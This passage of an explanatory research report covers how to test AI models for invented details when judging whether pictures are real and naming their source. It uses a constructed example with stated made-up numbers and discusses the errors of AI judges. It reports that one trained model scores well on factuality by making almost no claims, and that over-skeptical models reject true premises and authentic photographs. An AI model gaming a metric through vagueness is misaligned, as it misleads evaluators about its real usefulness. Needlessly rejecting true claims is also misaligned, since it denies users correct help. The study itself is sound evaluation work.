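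OpenAI still reports the first two kinds of measure. According to its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 per cent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. Neither document separates invented details from real ones attached to the wrong thing, or errors in the main answer from errors in the material supporting it.

### A constructed example

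The numbers in this example are made up. Two models each judge 100 pictures, and both get 80 right and 20 wrong without abstaining. Graders then label the specifics in their answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct specifics | 84 | 220 |
| Misattached specifics | 6 | 110 |
| Fabricated specifics | 4 | 30 |
| Unverifiable specifics | 6 | 40 |
| Wrong-verdict answers with an invention | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
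| Right-verdict answers with an invention | 4 of 80 | 48 of 80 |

The measures are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Specifics per answer | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Confabulated share | 10% | 35% |
| Chance of invention after a wrong verdict | 25% | 90% |
| Chance of invention after a right verdict | 5% | 60% |

A test that scored only verdicts would rank the models equally and give full marks to 48 of the 66 answers in which Model B invented something. A grader who checked only whether each name exists would catch 30 of Model B's 140 confabulated specifics.

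Model B does give more correct details, 220 against 84, so someone who checks every detail might prefer it.

The confabulated share is uncertain because some details can't be verified. If all of those details were false, the share would rise to 16 per cent for Model A and 45 per cent for Model B. Reporting both ends of the range is more honest than assuming the unverifiable details are all true or all false.

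The figures for wrong verdicts come from only 20 answers per model. With five inventions in 20 answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 49 per cent, so a proper test would need more pictures. Model B's higher rate after wrong verdicts also wouldn't prove that it invents details to defend mistakes, because a confusing picture could cause both the mistake and the invention.

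### Pictures and prompts for the test

It is easiest to identify invented details when the testers know where a picture came from. Three kinds of picture are useful.

| Picture | Right verdict | Ideal answer about its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the test | Fake | No photographer, filming date or original news outlet |
| Authentic and published with a credit | Real | The credited photographer, place and date |
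| Authentic and never published | Real | Whatever the scene reveals, and an admission that the photographer is unknown |

Any photographer a model names for a generated picture is wrong, so testers don't have to prove that the person doesn't exist. They should record separately what the picture depicts. A fake video of Ben Gurion Airport does depict that airport, so a model that names the airport isn't inventing anything, but it is if it names someone who filmed the video.

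Unpublished authentic photographs test whether a model can reach the right verdict and still state that it can't identify the source. Published photographs test whether it can supply a source when one is available.

Models may invent more details about obscure authentic pictures than about generated ones. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about artworks and research papers, some made up and others real but little known. Models were more likely to abstain on the made-up items. The researchers suggest that a model usually has some traces of a real but obscure item, which makes it more likely to guess.

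Testers should pair each picture with at least two prompts, one that asks only whether the picture is real and one that also asks who took it, where and when. The first prompt shows how often the model invents details without being asked for them, and comparing the two shows how much asking increases invention. A third prompt could add that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, and others could vary what the user seems to believe. Testers should run each prompt several times, because invented details often change between attempts.

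### Proving that something does not exist

Outside a constructed test, graders may be unable to confirm that a photographer or a small news outlet doesn't exist. Failing to find a name is weak evidence that it was invented, and how weak depends on where they looked. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked claims in AI-written biographies using VeriScore, a later metric related to FActScore. When they replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote at length. The article supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

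A practical approach is for graders to agree in advance on where to search, such as the major photo agencies, two reverse image search engines and the outlet's own archive. They could then label anything they don't find as unverifiable, unless other evidence contradicts it. The best such evidence is often an existing credit. If Reuters credits a different photographer with a picture, "John Smith took it" is false, even if there are photographers named John Smith.

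Misattached details need a different check, because a search will find them. *MISHAP-Bench* warns its judge that a search result that "only lands on the right topic" doesn't confirm a claim. For a picture, the grader should ask for evidence that mentions or contains that picture, such as an agency page showing the photograph with its credit. A press release about Freek Vonk and anacondas isn't enough.

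This checking takes a lot of work because an answer can contain many details. *EAVer* (2026) uses a single AI agent to check a whole answer and reuse evidence across related claims. This works well for pictures because one agency page can be enough to check the photographer, place and date.

### Errors by AI judges

AI models are good at extracting claims, but they don't always extract the same ones from the same answer. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check in which 409 of 410 extracted claims were faithful to the original answers and only three claims had been missed. But when Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's extraction twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists less than half the time. A measure such as specifics per answer can therefore vary between runs even when the answers are the same.

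The judges' verdicts on claims are less reliable still, and their errors can be lopsided. Two researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 per cent of the claims it had accepted, but only 65 per cent of those it had rejected. Suppose a judge with these error rates accepts 60 per cent of a model's claims. The apparent share of unsupported claims is 40 per cent, but the corrected share is

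0.60 × 0.03 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.28

or 28 per cent. These error rates won't hold for pictures, so researchers would have to measure new ones by having people check random samples of the accepted and rejected claims.

An average error rate can also hide where a judge is weakest. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims from AI answers about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. If the same holds for pictures, a judge might do better on background about an expedition than on who filmed the clip, so the manual check should cover both. Flagging claims that the answering model seems unsure of can't replace the manual check, because such detectors respond less to the inventions that follow a first error.

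### Scoring well by saying little

A model can reduce its share of false claims by making fewer claims. Min and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in 2023, and Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case. They trained the same base model with five methods meant to make it more factual. One method, FAITH, produced biographies so short that they contained only 0.6 checkable claims on average, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. It still had the highest share of supported claims, 37 per cent against 35.

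The way answers without claims are scored can reverse the result. On another set of prompts, most of FAITH's answers contained no claims. Its average score was 10 per cent when those answers counted as zero and 78 per cent when they were left out.

One remedy is to measure how much correct information an answer contains. VeriScore combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with a form of recall. If an answer has *S* supported claims and a good answer should have about *K*, then

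recall = min(1, *S*/*K*)

and the final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Amatya and colleagues used *K* = 20 for biographies, and on this combined score FAITH came last. But the choice of *K* matters. Deriving it from a different group of models shifted the scores by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

Any reward for quantity also encourages padding. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of the long answers. Removing such claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points. Padding is easier to avoid in questions about a picture's origin, because the only details expected are the photographer, place, date and first publication. A grader can count the correct ones and give no credit for general facts about what the picture shows, such as a snake.

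A vague answer is also sometimes the best one available. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a model that became vaguer after training meant to make it more factual, and notes that vague answers are not necessarily bad. "I can't tell who took this" should get full marks if the photograph is unpublished, but none if a simple search would identify the photographer. Including both kinds of photograph prevents a model from scoring well by always being vague or always being detailed.

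In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to follow instructions about how confident it should be in the information it gives. They made the training examples by removing the least certain facts from the model's answers. When they asked for complete certainty, the share of biographies with no unsupported facts rose from zero to 23.6 per cent. More than three-quarters still contained at least one unsupported fact.

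### The cost of too much doubt

A model that challenges every claim will catch many false ones but also reject true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen tested methods for making models notice false premises in questions (*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, 2026). The methods that handled false premises best tended to do worst on ordinary questions, because they "corrected" premises that were true.

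The weak step was fact-checking, in which the researchers gave models individual premises and asked whether each was true. Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96 per cent of the false premises from questions about cancer but accepted only 31 per cent of the true ones. On simpler facts from Wikidata, a public database, it rejected 94 per cent of the false premises and accepted 76 per cent of the true ones.

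False premises are also rarer in ordinary use than in many benchmarks. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found a false premise in about 13 per cent. When they weighted the scores to match that rate, answering the question directly worked better than any method that looked for false premises.

A rough calculation with the Wikidata figures shows why. If 13 of 100 premises are false, the checker correctly rejects about 12 of them but also rejects about 21 of the 87 true ones. Correct rejections outnumber mistaken ones only when more than about 20 per cent of the premises are false.

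The share of fakes among pictures that people submit for checking may well exceed that level, since a viral clip is more likely to be fake than a family photograph. That would favour more checking, but a chatbot could still wrongly reject authentic photographs. A developer who tuned a chatbot only on fakes could improve its score while making this error more likely, as the Tow Center's models sometimes rejected authentic photographs. The test therefore needs enough authentic pictures to measure how often a model rejects a genuine photograph or a correct credit, and researchers should report that rate next to the rate of invention.
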